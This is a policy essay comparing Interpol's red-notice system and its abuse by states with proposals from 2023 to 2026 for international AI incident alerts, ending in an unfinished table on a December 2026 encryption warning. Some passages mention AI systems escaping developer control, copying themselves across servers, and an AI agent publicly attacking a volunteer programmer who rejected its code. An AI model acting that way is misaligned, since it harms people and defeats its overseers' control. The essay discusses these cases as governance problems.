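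The review attributed the missing email of 22 November to human error and found no "systemic weakness". That finding seems inconsistent with its description of the department's computer systems as "more akin to a patch-work quilt" than a functional platform.

Interpol withdrew the red notice quickly once it knew about al-Araibi's asylum. A lawyer quoted by Crikey could not see on what legal basis Thailand was still holding him. The likely explanation, given in the Australian review, is that Thailand might have detained him at Bahrain's request even without a red notice. Euronews (2019) describes more than two months of diplomacy and lobbying by rights and sports organisations. Thai prosecutors dropped the case only after Bahrain withdrew its request, according to Al Jazeera's *Thailand frees Bahraini refugee footballer Hakeem al-Araibi*. Al-Araibi became an Australian citizen a month later.

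### Idris Hasan in Casablanca

Hasan, whose official Chinese name is Yidiresi Aishan, is a Uyghur from Xinjiang who moved to Turkey in 2012. He worked there as an engineer, translated for other exiles and helped collect testimony about abuses in Xinjiang. Most of the dates below come from MENA Rights Group's *Morocco frees Uyghur activist at risk of extradition to China*. The dates 11 and 13 August 2021 come from *Morocco* (2025), in which ILAAD, a group that campaigns against arbitrary detention, summarises a UN ruling.

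| Date | Event | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2017 | Interpol publishes the red notice | – |
| 19 July 2021 | Moroccan police arrest Hasan at Casablanca airport | 0 |
| 2 August 2021 | The press reports that Interpol has suspended the notice | 14 |
| 11 August 2021 | Interpol tells the Rabat bureau that it has cancelled the notice | 23 |
| 13 August 2021 | Morocco receives China's own request to hold him | 25 |
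| 15 December 2021 | Morocco's Court of Cassation approves his extradition | 149 |
| 20 December 2021 | The UN Committee against Torture asks Morocco to wait | 154 |
| 15 July 2024 | The committee rules against extradition | 1,092 |
| 12 February 2025 | Morocco releases him | 1,304 |

The notice was more than four years old when it led to Hasan's arrest in Morocco. A Turkish court had ordered his release from a deportation centre four days after Interpol published the notice, according to Safeguard Defenders' *Extradition in Morocco, Interpol and secretive agreement with Turkey*. Turkey detained him twice more but later gave him a residence permit. Nobody had told him about the notice when he landed in Casablanca on his way to seek asylum in Europe.

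China accused Hasan of belonging to the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which the United States had removed from its list of terrorist organisations in 2020. The review task force already existed when Interpol published the notice, so its staff presumably approved it. Lew reports in *Xinjiang* that Interpol cancelled the notice after receiving "new information" but would not explain further. Safeguard Defenders suspects that Interpol was mainly reacting to press coverage. Hasan's wife asked for the new information before a court hearing in September 2021. Interpol returned her request because it needed a power of attorney from Hasan, who was in prison. His lawyers could tell the judges that Interpol had cancelled the notice but couldn't show them why.

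By then China no longer needed the notice. Morocco had told Beijing about the arrest on 20 July. On 13 August the Beijing bureau wrote to the Rabat bureau, citing the two countries' extradition treaty, and asked it to "keep him in custody until the extradition is completed". The treaty gave China 45 days from 20 July to send a formal request. On 1 September, two days before the deadline, the Moroccan court learned that the request had arrived.

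Magri and Bromund warn that a government can write directly to another country's bureau after Interpol has rejected its notice, as in the message of 13 August. They explain in EJIL: Talk! that Interpol's databases contain no record of such messages unless the sender copies in the General Secretariat or consents.

The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention later ruled that Hasan's detention was arbitrary. MENA Rights Group's *UN Working Group declares detention of Uyghur asylum seeker in Morocco arbitrary* (2025) interprets this to mean that Morocco had no legal basis for holding him once Interpol had annulled the notice. ILAAD gives a narrower account, in which the experts objected to the two days of detention between the cancellation and China's request, and to Hasan's lack of a lawyer in the first days. If ILAAD is right, the notice justified the detention until 11 August and China's request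 justified it from 13 August, so the cancellation removed the legal basis for only two days.

The torture committee probably saved Hasan from extradition, but Morocco kept him in prison for the 31 months the committee took to decide. He waited almost seven more months after it ruled in his favour. According to MENA Rights Group, the Moroccan government acknowledged in another case that its law does not provide for the release of people waiting for the committee's decision.

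Diplomacy seems to have ended the case. Ingram (2025), in *Morocco Finally Frees Uyghur Dissident Idris Hasan*, quotes a Uyghur campaigner who credits Hasan's release to the British, Canadian and American embassies and a UN decision to recognise him as a refugee. Hasan reached the United States two days after his release, according to Amnesty International's *Morocco/Western Sahara*, and now lives in Canada with his wife and children. He told Tatlow that he did not understand why Interpol had not looked into his life before circulating the notice. El Aoudani (2026), in *Interpol retire son avis de recherche, mais il passe 43 mois*, reports that he has stopped travelling.

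### What a withdrawal cannot undo

Interpol can delete a notice from its own database within minutes, but other countries may have copied it. At the time of the al-Araibi case, Australia was adding 600 red notices a month to its border alert list, about half the rate at which Interpol published them in 2018. An officer has to delete each copy, and a busy office may miss the message that a notice has been withdrawn or leave it in a colleague's inbox, as happened in Canberra.

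An arrest also starts a case under national law, which Interpol cannot withdraw because it did not bring it. Once a prosecutor has asked a court to approve extradition, the judge considers the treaty and the requesting country's papers, and a cancelled notice may be only one argument for the defence.

The most lasting effect is that the requesting government learns where the person is. The Chinese government knew on 20 July 2021 that Hasan was in a Moroccan cell, and nothing Interpol did afterwards could change that. Similarly, if an AI alert revealed too much about a dangerous capability, its readers would still know the details after the sender withdrew it.

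The other two problems are easier to reduce. Suppose six governments ban a foreign company's model under their own laws because of a false alert that it helps people make pathogens. Recalling the alert would not lift the bans. The channel could make copied warnings expire after 30 days unless it renewed them, and could ask each government to report what it had done, so that it would know which ones to contact after a recall. It should also explain why it withdrew an alert, in more detail than "new information", because a regulator defending a ban in court, or a company challenging one, would need the reasons.

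### Turkey's cancelled passports

A government can also strand a critic abroad without asking for a notice. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey cancelled the passports of large numbers of people it accused of links to the preacher Fethullah Gülen or to banned groups. Turkish exiles and their lawyers say it then reported many of these passports to Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents.

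Suppose a Turkish teacher who lost her job after the coup now lives in Nairobi and flies to Vienna for a conference. The Austrian border officer scans her passport, and the database shows it as revoked. According to Interpol's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)*, the authorities refuse boarding or entry to someone with an invalid document and seize it. She cannot continue her journey or easily return to Kenya. To get a new passport, she would normally go to a Turkish consulate, which she has good reason to avoid. The problem could also arise before she leaves home, because Interpol lets some private companies check passport numbers when customers book tickets.

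Nobody has accused the teacher in this example of a crime, so the review task force has no charge to examine and a judge has no warrant to question. The border officer does not need to trust Turkey's opinion of her either, because each country decides which of its own passports are valid. An entry marked "revoked" may accurately describe what the Turkish government did. Interpol advises travellers not to use a passport they have reported lost or stolen, but this is of little help to someone whose government made the report.

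One of the best-known cases involves Enes Kanter, a Turkish basketball player in the NBA and a critic of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Romanian border police stopped him at Bucharest airport in May 2017 because Turkey had cancelled his passport. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Abuse of the Interpol System by Turkey* (2017), a report by Turkish exiles, includes him among its cases involving Interpol's passport database. Kanter was famous and lived in the United States, and he was soon able to fly on to London, but a teacher without those advantages might have to wait much longer.

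The scale of the practice is disputed. Proto Thema's *Interpol removes Turkey from database after Ankara uploads 60,000 wanted Gulenist names* (2017) repeats a Turkish newspaper's report that Interpol had blocked Turkey's access for almost a year and called the names "an issue of trust". The Heritage Foundation's *Is Turkey Trying to Harass US Service Members Through Interpol?* treats the same report as an allegation. *Report on Turkey's Abuse of INTERPOL's Stolen and Lost Travel Documents Database*, by TALI, a group that defends Turkish lawyers, describes the emergency decrees used to cancel passports. A Just Security article and Statewatch's 2023 open letter, *Interpol must halt Turkey's use of databases to pursue dissidents*, estimate how many passports or people were affected.

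| Number | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | People whom Turkey allegedly tried to report to Interpol | Proto Thema, from a Turkish newspaper |
| 125,678 | People who lost public jobs under the emergency decrees | TALI, from official statements |
| Tens of thousands | Passports that Turkey cancelled unlawfully after the coup attempt | Just Security |
| More than 300,000 | Citizens unable to travel because of cancelled passports | Statewatch |

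None of these numbers shows how many passports Turkey entered in Interpol's database. The largest comes from campaigners and covers cancellations inside Turkey, which may not all have been reported to Interpol. The 60,000 may refer to names rather than passports.

Accounts of Interpol's response differ. The newspaper reported that Interpol had blocked Turkey since July 2016. Just Security, relying on leaked Turkish intelligence documents, says that Interpol restricted Turkey's use of red notices and other systems in 2018, and that Turkey then used the passport file to get around the restrictions. Both accounts could be partly right if Interpol restricted different systems at different times, but a complete block from 2016 is hard to reconcile with Turkey's continued use of the file.

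The strongest evidence that Interpol intervened comes from Turkey. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's abuse of Interpol exposed* cites a statement of 20 May 2018 in which the Turkish Interior Ministry said Interpol had removed cases filed by Turkish police. The ministry had little reason to invent this, but its statement doesn't establish how many records Interpol removed or whether new ones replaced them. According to Turkish Minute, the files leaked to Disclose in 2026 also describe Turkey using cancelled passports in this way. EIN, an immigration law site, reports that a parliamentary committee heard similar evidence about false reports of stolen documents.

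The open letter asks Interpol to delete every such record that lacks evidence of a court order. Turkey's Constitutional Court has ruled that only a court may order these revocations, so Interpol could apply this test under Turkish law without judging Turkish politics. But deleting a record would only stop foreign border systems from flagging the passport. Turkey would still consider the passport cancelled, and its consulates could refuse to renew it.

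### Dolkun Isa, Meng Hongwei and pressure from inside

China has sometimes had more direct influence at Interpol than an ordinary member. In November 2016 the General Assembly elected Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, to a four-year term as president. The president chairs the Assembly and the Executive Committee, but the General Secretariat decides on notices. Critics of China still feared that a serving vice-minister would protect China's requests.

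The case of Dolkun Isa suggests that Meng either could not or did not do so. Isa, a Uyghur campaigner who became a German citizen in 2006, had been the subject of a red notice for well over a decade because China accused him of terrorism. India cancelled his visa in 2016, and Italian police briefly detained him in Rome the next year. Interpol deleted the notice in February 2018, while Meng was still president.

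Seven months later Meng flew from France to China and disappeared. His last message to his wife in Lyon was a picture of a knife, which she took to mean he was in danger. Interpol asked China for an explanation. On 7 October 2018 the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol said it had received his resignation with immediate effect. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife, who received asylum in France, calls the case political and has taken legal action against Interpol for failing to protect him.

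Nobody has produced good evidence that Beijing punished Meng for allowing Isa's notice to be withdrawn, though some commentators have wondered whether it did. China, a member state, detained Interpol's president, and the organisation replaced him within weeks. An AI channel could remove the conflict of interest by barring its president from holding office in a national government, but it could not protect a president who went home to a government that wanted to arrest them.

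Isa still has trouble travelling. On 20 July 2026 Morocco refused him entry at Casablanca, where he was due to attend a summit on religious freedom, according to Atlasinfo's *Le Maroc refuse l'entrée sur son territoire à l'ancien président du Congrès* (2026). The article describes the refusal as an immigration decision and does not give the old notice as the reason. Red Notice Monitor reports that Morocco had strengthened its security cooperation with China the previous year. This seems a likelier explanation than the notice, which Interpol deleted eight years ago.

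China also pressures people through their families and friends. Human Rights Watch (2018) interviewed five people named in red notices and found that Chinese authorities had harassed or punished their relatives to make them return. In another case, French police arrested a businessman known as H. in Bordeaux in March 2021. While he awaited an extradition hearing, his old friend Jack Ma, one of China's richest men, phoned him at the authorities' request and said "I'm the only one who can persuade you to return", according to a transcript seen by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Keith and Davies (2026) report in *The Red Notice Trap* that a senior Hong Kong security official told H. his red notice would disappear if he went back. This offer makes it hard to believe that China wanted the notice only to bring a suspect to trial. The French court refused to extradite H., and the files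 commission deleted his data in January 2022.

China's influence is still an issue. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, opened Interpol's General Assembly in Hong Kong on 30 November 2026 by presenting the city as a security "super-connector" and promoting "proactive disruption" through Interpol. *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes these ideas as deeply threatening for exiles. Hong Kong is not a separate member, so its requests go through China's bureau. Since July 2023, Hong Kong has issued national security warrants and bounties for 34 people overseas. Keith and Davies point out that some notices from China and Hong Kong are legitimate.

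### How far the refugee policy protects people

Under its 2015 refugee policy, Interpol will refuse or delete a red notice if the person has confirmed status as a refugee or asylum seeker and the request comes from the country where they fear persecution. It also considers whether the country that granted protection did so for political reasons directed against the requesting state. This condition is sensible in principle, but it could lead to long arguments between hostile governments.

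The al-Araibi case is evidence both for and against the policy. Interpol withdrew the notice within about three days of his arrest, once it learned he was a refugee, but the policy failed to stop the notice from being issued because no Australian official had told Interpol of his status. The Canberra bureau would have needed the immigration department's permission to do so. Governments have good reason to keep asylum files confidential, since a leak could reveal a refugee's whereabouts to the country they fled, so the task force has no complete list of refugees to check.

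A notice can also remain in place after its subject receives asylum. Yaser Örnek became the subject of a Turkish red notice in 2019 over alleged links to the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a banned militant group, and received refugee status in 2020. In July 2022 German police stopped him in Bavaria and held him for 12 days before Interpol removed the notice, according to Turkish Minute's summary of Disclose's reporting. Interpol apparently depended on someone telling it about his new status, which nobody did effectively for two years.

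Hasan had no refugee status when he landed in Casablanca. He had planned to apply for asylum in Europe, so the policy gave him little protection on the journey there.

According to Red Notice Monitor, the policy itself might change, because in 2025 the General Assembly decided to emphasise the part of the constitution that refers to national laws and human rights when it interprets the data rules. The effect on refugees is still unclear. In the meantime, national governments could improve the policy with little effort by checking for a red notice whenever they grant asylum and asking the refugee for consent to inform Interpol. After the al-Araibi case, Australia promised to check daily that its emails had gone out, use shared inboxes more, and consider how to warn refugees about travelling. Either of the first two measures might have kept al-Araibi out of prison.

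### What national laws can stop

A country can also limit what its own officials do with a notice. In December 2021 the United States enacted the Transnational Repression Accountability and Prevention Act, or TRAP Act, as part of its defence authorisation act for 2022. The TRAP Act prohibits federal agencies from extraditing anyone solely on the basis of a red notice or diffusion. It also requires the Justice and State departments to report to Congress on how other countries abuse Interpol.

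The prohibition probably changed little in practice, because American extradition already required a treaty request and a court hearing. The reports may be more useful. Red Notice Monitor's *INTERPOL has a China problem* cites them as one way outsiders can monitor misuse, and they give Congress a regular chance to ask why American officials keep cooperating with a particular government.

The law's biggest gap is deportation. *Disguised Extradition*, an article in a Harvard law journal, explains that Immigration and Customs Enforcement seeks out foreigners with red notices to detain and deport them, generally without properly checking the notices' contents. A Kazakh banker who has overstayed a visa could therefore be deported to Kazakhstan without an extradition case ever reaching a judge.

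This gap matters because governments that pursue exiles often avoid extradition. According to Chinese figures cited by Keith and Davies, Beijing's campaign against fugitives abroad, Operation Sky Net, brought 14,048 people back to China in its first ten years, from over 120 countries. Extradition accounted for just 79 of them.

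## Proposals for international AI alerts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez proposed an international body that could issue "red notices" about dangerous AI systems. He was a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Gutierrez deliberately borrowed from Interpol, but later proposals mostly started from other models, such as nuclear and health alerts. Some of their ideas still resemble Interpol's.

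### A red notice for AI systems

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, including this one. They describe it as drawing on Interpol, on the panel that assesses climate science for governments, and on the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. The new body would deal with "shared large-scale high-risk harms" that AI causes directly or indirectly. It would have four main parts:

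- a forum of member states, which adopts decisions by supermajority
- an external board of experts
- a permanent secretariat, which works from an information and enforcement network and can issue red notices
- an arbitration board, which hears complaints from member states and from AI developers who contest a notice.

The supermajority requirement applies to the forum's decisions. The secretariat issues the notices, so a warning would apparently not have to wait for a vote.

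Suppose an agency in Kenya finds that a popular chatbot gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The agency reports this to the secretariat, whose staff and experts presumably test the chatbot themselves. If they confirm the finding, the secretariat warns governments and others who may be affected. If the developer thinks the test was flawed, it can then go to the arbitration board.

Interpol's files commission is a precedent for such a board, but AI developers would have far more money and better lawyers than most exiles who challenge Interpol notices. Suspending a contested notice would protect a developer from a false alarm, but if the board did so automatically, a rich company could suppress a true warning for months. The board would therefore need technical staff who could repeat a disputed test within days.

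"Orange notice" might have been a better name, since Gutierrez's secretariat would be warning about a thing, whereas Interpol's red notices ask police to hold a person. The name "red notice" could also lead some regulators to treat an AI alert as an order to ban the product, much as some police forces treat Interpol's red notices as arrest warrants.

In the short essay *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency*, Gutierrez (2024) gives the reasoning behind a body of this kind, but does not mention red notices. The body would identify dangers, coordinate responses and enforce what its members agreed. Responses could range from asking for voluntary standards to imposing compulsory rules. The body could also authorise public institutions and private organisations in each country to do the enforcing.

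Enforcement goes well beyond Interpol's role, and governments would probably be slower to join a body that could compel them to act. Gutierrez hoped to make joining easier by limiting the work to a narrow set of dangers that countries with very different needs would all want to prevent.

He also argued that the body should be open to every state, whatever its political system, because any country might knowingly or unknowingly host a dangerous system or part of its supply chain. He suggested that a few influential countries could start the work and that the United Nations would ideally take it over. But the UN, like Interpol, does not admit Taiwan, so the same gap in membership would remain.

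### Whether a warning would come too late

Maas and Villalobos raise a possible objection to any international body that responds to AI emergencies. Once a dangerous system is in use, governments may find it very difficult to coordinate and carry out countermeasures, and they may be "far too slow" to deal with a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). The objection is not aimed at Gutierrez in particular. Few people had criticised such bodies at the time because few had proposed them.

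How much a delay in an alert matters depends on the danger. A model that copies itself between servers could spread to ten countries while officials are still translating the alert. A late alert about a flaw in hospital software still helps, because each hospital that installs the fix is safer even if others were attacked the day before. A late alert about a stolen model may also help, since the thieves may need time to put the model to use.

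Interpol's record suggests that most of the delay comes after a warning is sent. More than three years after its first notice about the scam centres, Interpol was still asking members to share intelligence faster, and a quicker network would not have helped much. Governments could save more time by agreeing in advance how each will respond to a particular kind of alert, and by sending alerts about dangers that developers find in testing, before release.

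Building the institution takes time as well. Maas and Villalobos cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. They also point to two warning systems that AI researchers had overlooked: the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency, and a 1986 convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents. Three years after Maas and Villalobos wrote, researchers used both as models for deciding when to raise an alarm about AI.

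### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

An official woken at three in the morning would struggle to decide whether an incident counted as a "shared large-scale high-risk harm". Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, published in April, tried to replace that judgement with a flowchart. Most of them belonged to a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, and they worked with The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that studies AI governance. They collected 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria:

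1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does the incident fall outside the agreed scope, for instance because it concerns military use?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights (the files that make up a trained model) of a dangerous system? Has a system escaped its developer's control?
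4. **Pattern.** Is the incident one of several with a common cause, so that officials should assess them together?
5. **Severity.** How bad is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Will it cross borders, and do countries need to cooperate to contain it?
7. **Irreversibility.** Could it do permanent harm beyond the country where it began?
8. **Near miss.** Did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that other countries or developers may share?

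An incident can lead to *escalation*, which mobilises an international response; an *alert*, which offers information or practical support; or no action. If someone steals the weights of a model that can write attack software, the third criterion leads directly to escalation, even if no one has been harmed yet. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the time to intervene in such cases is short and that no single organisation can see the whole danger.

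Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the flowchart because officials can rarely establish in the first hours whether anyone caused an incident on purpose, and because international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out would also help rivals use the same channel, since a government could report an incident without accusing anyone.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

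| Incident | Relevant facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code | State-sponsored hackers linked to China targeted critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Thousands of users, acting separately, made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, some of them of minors | Escalation |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Researchers got into it in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
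| Psychological harm from chatbots | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalation |
| AI agent's attack on a programmer | The agent publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | The authorities stopped it, and nobody confirmed that AI had played a part | No action |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Military use, so outside the scope | No action |
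| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a violent user | The user later carried out a school shooting, but AI was not among the causes | No action |
| Russian fake-news campaign | Military intelligence used AI to mass-produce articles | Escalation |
| Russian poisoning of training data | More than 280 websites spread false stories, which ten chatbots repeated about a third of the time | Escalation |

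Three of the five escalated cases are operations linked to China or Russia, whose membership a worldwide channel would most need. Neither government would welcome a bulletin naming its own spies, but the channel could describe the technique without naming the culprit. Interpol's members agreed to do this in 1984 for technical information from politically motivated crimes.

The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the flowchart's questions. The question about AI's role comes before the immediate triggers, so an official could dismiss a warning about a biological weapon because nobody yet knew where the plotters got their instructions. This did not matter in India, since the authorities had already stopped the plot. In an ongoing case, a reasonable suspicion that AI was involved should be enough to continue to the next question. The researchers let officials record how confident they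 are about the cause, which may solve the problem if officials are willing to proceed when their confidence is low.

The researchers acknowledge that ten incidents are a small sample and that other assessors might judge the same facts differently. They suggest exercises in which people from several organisations apply the criteria to the same events.

### How existing rules miss incidents

The researchers also compared their criteria with two sets of incident-reporting rules for developers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency services office. The April paper identifies three features of such rules that could cause serious incidents to go unreported.

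If the rules require proof of harm, a report may come only after the damage is irreversible. A developer may see an intruder copying a model's weights but cannot see what the thieves do with them in another country.

Judging each incident separately is another problem, because a single deepfake may fall well below the threshold for an international response even when thousands of people are making similar ones. The paper suggests grouping incidents that occur within a set period and share a cause, such as the same model or adversary.

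The remaining problem is that legal definitions are hard to apply quickly. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident can include an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A court could spend months deciding whether an incident meets that definition, but an engineer who has to decide within hours needs a measurable criterion, perhaps the number of people affected.

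A later version of the paper adds a fourth weakness, which is that rules triggered by events can miss a harm that is always present. The psychological harm to ChatGPT users, for example, has no specific start date. The researchers recommend measuring the normal level of harm and reporting a sudden or sustained rise above it. This requires years of comparable data, most of which belongs to the developers.

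This leads to what the paper calls "detection asymmetry". Developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least reason to report it, while the officials who could judge the harm never hear of the event that caused it. The researchers conclude that reporting should be compulsory. That seems right for developers, but a channel that took reports only from them would have missed the Russian fake-news campaign, which left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered it.

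The paper covers when to escalate but doesn't specify which institution would send the message, who would receive it or who could overrule it. Those choices would determine whether governments trusted the result. Even with a good flowchart, a government could manipulate the result if its own officials filled in the answers and nobody else could check them.

### The Future Society and Chatham House

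The Future Society published its main design for cross-border warnings in May 2026. Part of the groundwork was done in closed-door discussions in 2025. Experts there considered where governments could set enforceable limits on AI, and what institutions would need in order to prevent and prepare for serious incidents (The Future Society, 2026).

The May report sets out six pillars of cross-border incident infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. Caio Vieira Machado, who co-wrote it, also worked on the escalation criteria. The Future Society wants the infrastructure spread across countries, with governments, international bodies and leading AI companies jointly detecting and responding to incidents. All three groups would apparently send and receive warnings.

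Companies would have a much larger role than they do at Interpol, where they cannot request notices. A developer could warn a foreign government without waiting for its own government to pass the message on. Independent checking would also be more important, because a company might report a competitor's model or dispute a government's report about its own model.

In October 2026 The Future Society published two articles on stopping moderate incidents from becoming crises. It argued that governments need to detect and respond to incidents quickly at home, and need dedicated channels for sharing warnings with other countries. Interpol's national bureaus similarly combine a domestic role with a channel to other countries.

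Gomez and colleagues summarise its three levels of severity. An AI incident is limited and recoverable, an emergency is fast-moving and urgent, and a crisis causes large-scale harm, often across borders. An emergency depends mostly on speed and a crisis on damage, so a slow disaster could be a crisis without ever having been an emergency. Interpol's orange notice has a similar ambiguity.

Chatham House, a London research institute, would rely more on bodies that already exist. Its paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues from case studies that a crisis can produce lasting international agreement, and that this works best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. It recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until the agreements are up for approval.

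The silver notice shows a risk of this approach, since its draft rules went unused for about seven years. Without a budget and an office responsible for it, a draft agreement on AI alerts could easily be out of date when the crisis came.

Chatham House also suggests measures that would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, could extend its arrangements for crisis coordination to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's office for digital technology could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. Each institution would act when a crisis fell within its mandate and would presumably use its own methods for checking and correcting warnings.

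This would probably be the quickest way to start. If AI trading systems caused a run on several banks, the officials who needed to talk would already know one another. But a model that escaped from a laboratory might not clearly fall under anyone's mandate, and three institutions could each assume that another was handling it.

### The channel between the United States and China

Proposals for a direct arrangement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also date back to at least 2023. Maas and Villalobos describe one for a regime in which a third party would help to propose and police limits on AI. Another group of researchers wanted an agreement on autonomous military systems, modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They hoped it would reduce the risk of accidental escalation and make it clearer whether a machine's behaviour was intentional.

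On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that he called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, which was sensible because an argument about chips could have lasted for years.

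On the afternoon of 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' summit in Washington seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, they urged the two governments to develop "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua confirmed both the next day (*Urgent*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

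*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except for one term. The American version uses "SI incidents" and the Chinese one "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference may mean nothing. But an American official could later argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an SI incident. The two governments would do well to agree on what the terms cover before either has an embarrassing incident to report.

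The United States and China evidently agreed to a channel before designing it. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose. On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight.

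EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments would use a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models. By 17 November, neither had published a threshold for sending an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The governments have not announced any independent check on alerts or way for a company to contest one.

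Limiting alerts to a country's own models largely removes the incentive for false alarms. The US government could hardly use the channel to damage a Chinese company if it could report only on American ones. This protection is simpler than anything in Interpol's rules. The drawback is that a government must admit to a problem with a domestic model each time it sends an alert, and it may prefer to wait and hope the problem goes away.

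The limit also excludes some of the most useful warnings. If American researchers discovered that a Chinese model was helping terrorists or had been stolen, they would have no obvious way to use the channel. It might not cover a French model either. Because the channel connects governments, a company has to persuade its own government to use it, even when the company knows first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses of December 2026.

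Berkowitz writes that some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which suggests two leaders talking. In most AI incidents, however, engineers would need to talk first. If a model copied itself to foreign servers, a president could do little until somebody explained which servers and how to disconnect them.

If only the United States and China shared a hotline, other countries would depend on one of them to pass on a warning. In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for AI crisis hotlines with China in a speech at the Doha Forum (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to allow independent testing of their models before release.

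Separate hotlines between countries become unmanageable as more countries join. Connecting every pair would take 45 hotlines for ten countries and 19,110 for Interpol's 196 members. With a central hub, each country needs only one connection.

### Features borrowed from Interpol

Gutierrez's proposal is the clearest case of deliberate borrowing from Interpol. The other similarities in this table seem to have arisen because the designers faced similar problems.

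| Feature of the AI design | Closest feature of Interpol | Borrowed or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez's red notice | Red notice in name, orange notice in substance | Borrowed |
| Gutierrez's arbitration board | Files commission | Perhaps borrowed, though the World Trade Organization is another likely model |
| The two levels of response in the escalation criteria | Different kinds of notice for different purposes | Similar; the criteria draw on health, nuclear, aviation, finance and cybersecurity rules |
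| The Future Society's domestic capacity and foreign channels | National bureaus and I-24/7 | Similar |
| Chatham House's agreements drafted before a crisis | Draft rules for the silver notice | Similar |
| The US–China channel | Diffusion to a single country | Similar; commentators compare it to a Cold War hotline |

The US–China channel resembles an Interpol diffusion, except that no body like Interpol's General Secretariat reviews the alerts afterward. If China received a mistaken American alert, it would have to rely on the United States to admit the mistake.

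## Testing the model on the encryption warning of December 2026

In December 2026 governments had to pass on a real warning about a discovery made with AI before any of the proposed worldwide channels existed. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found, while testing unreleased models, that some of the encryption protecting the internet was weaker than cryptographers had thought. Encryption keeps payments, medical records and private messages unreadable to outsiders. Most countries rely on the same few algorithms, so a weakness in one affects both friends and enemies.

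### Who learned what, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and then consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement they published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret. In *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American networks. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. If the findings prompted that pause, the NSA knew of them one to two months before the public did, but it may have requested the pause as a precaution.

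Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes posts in which Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had also received a briefing.

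| Date | Who learned of the findings | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
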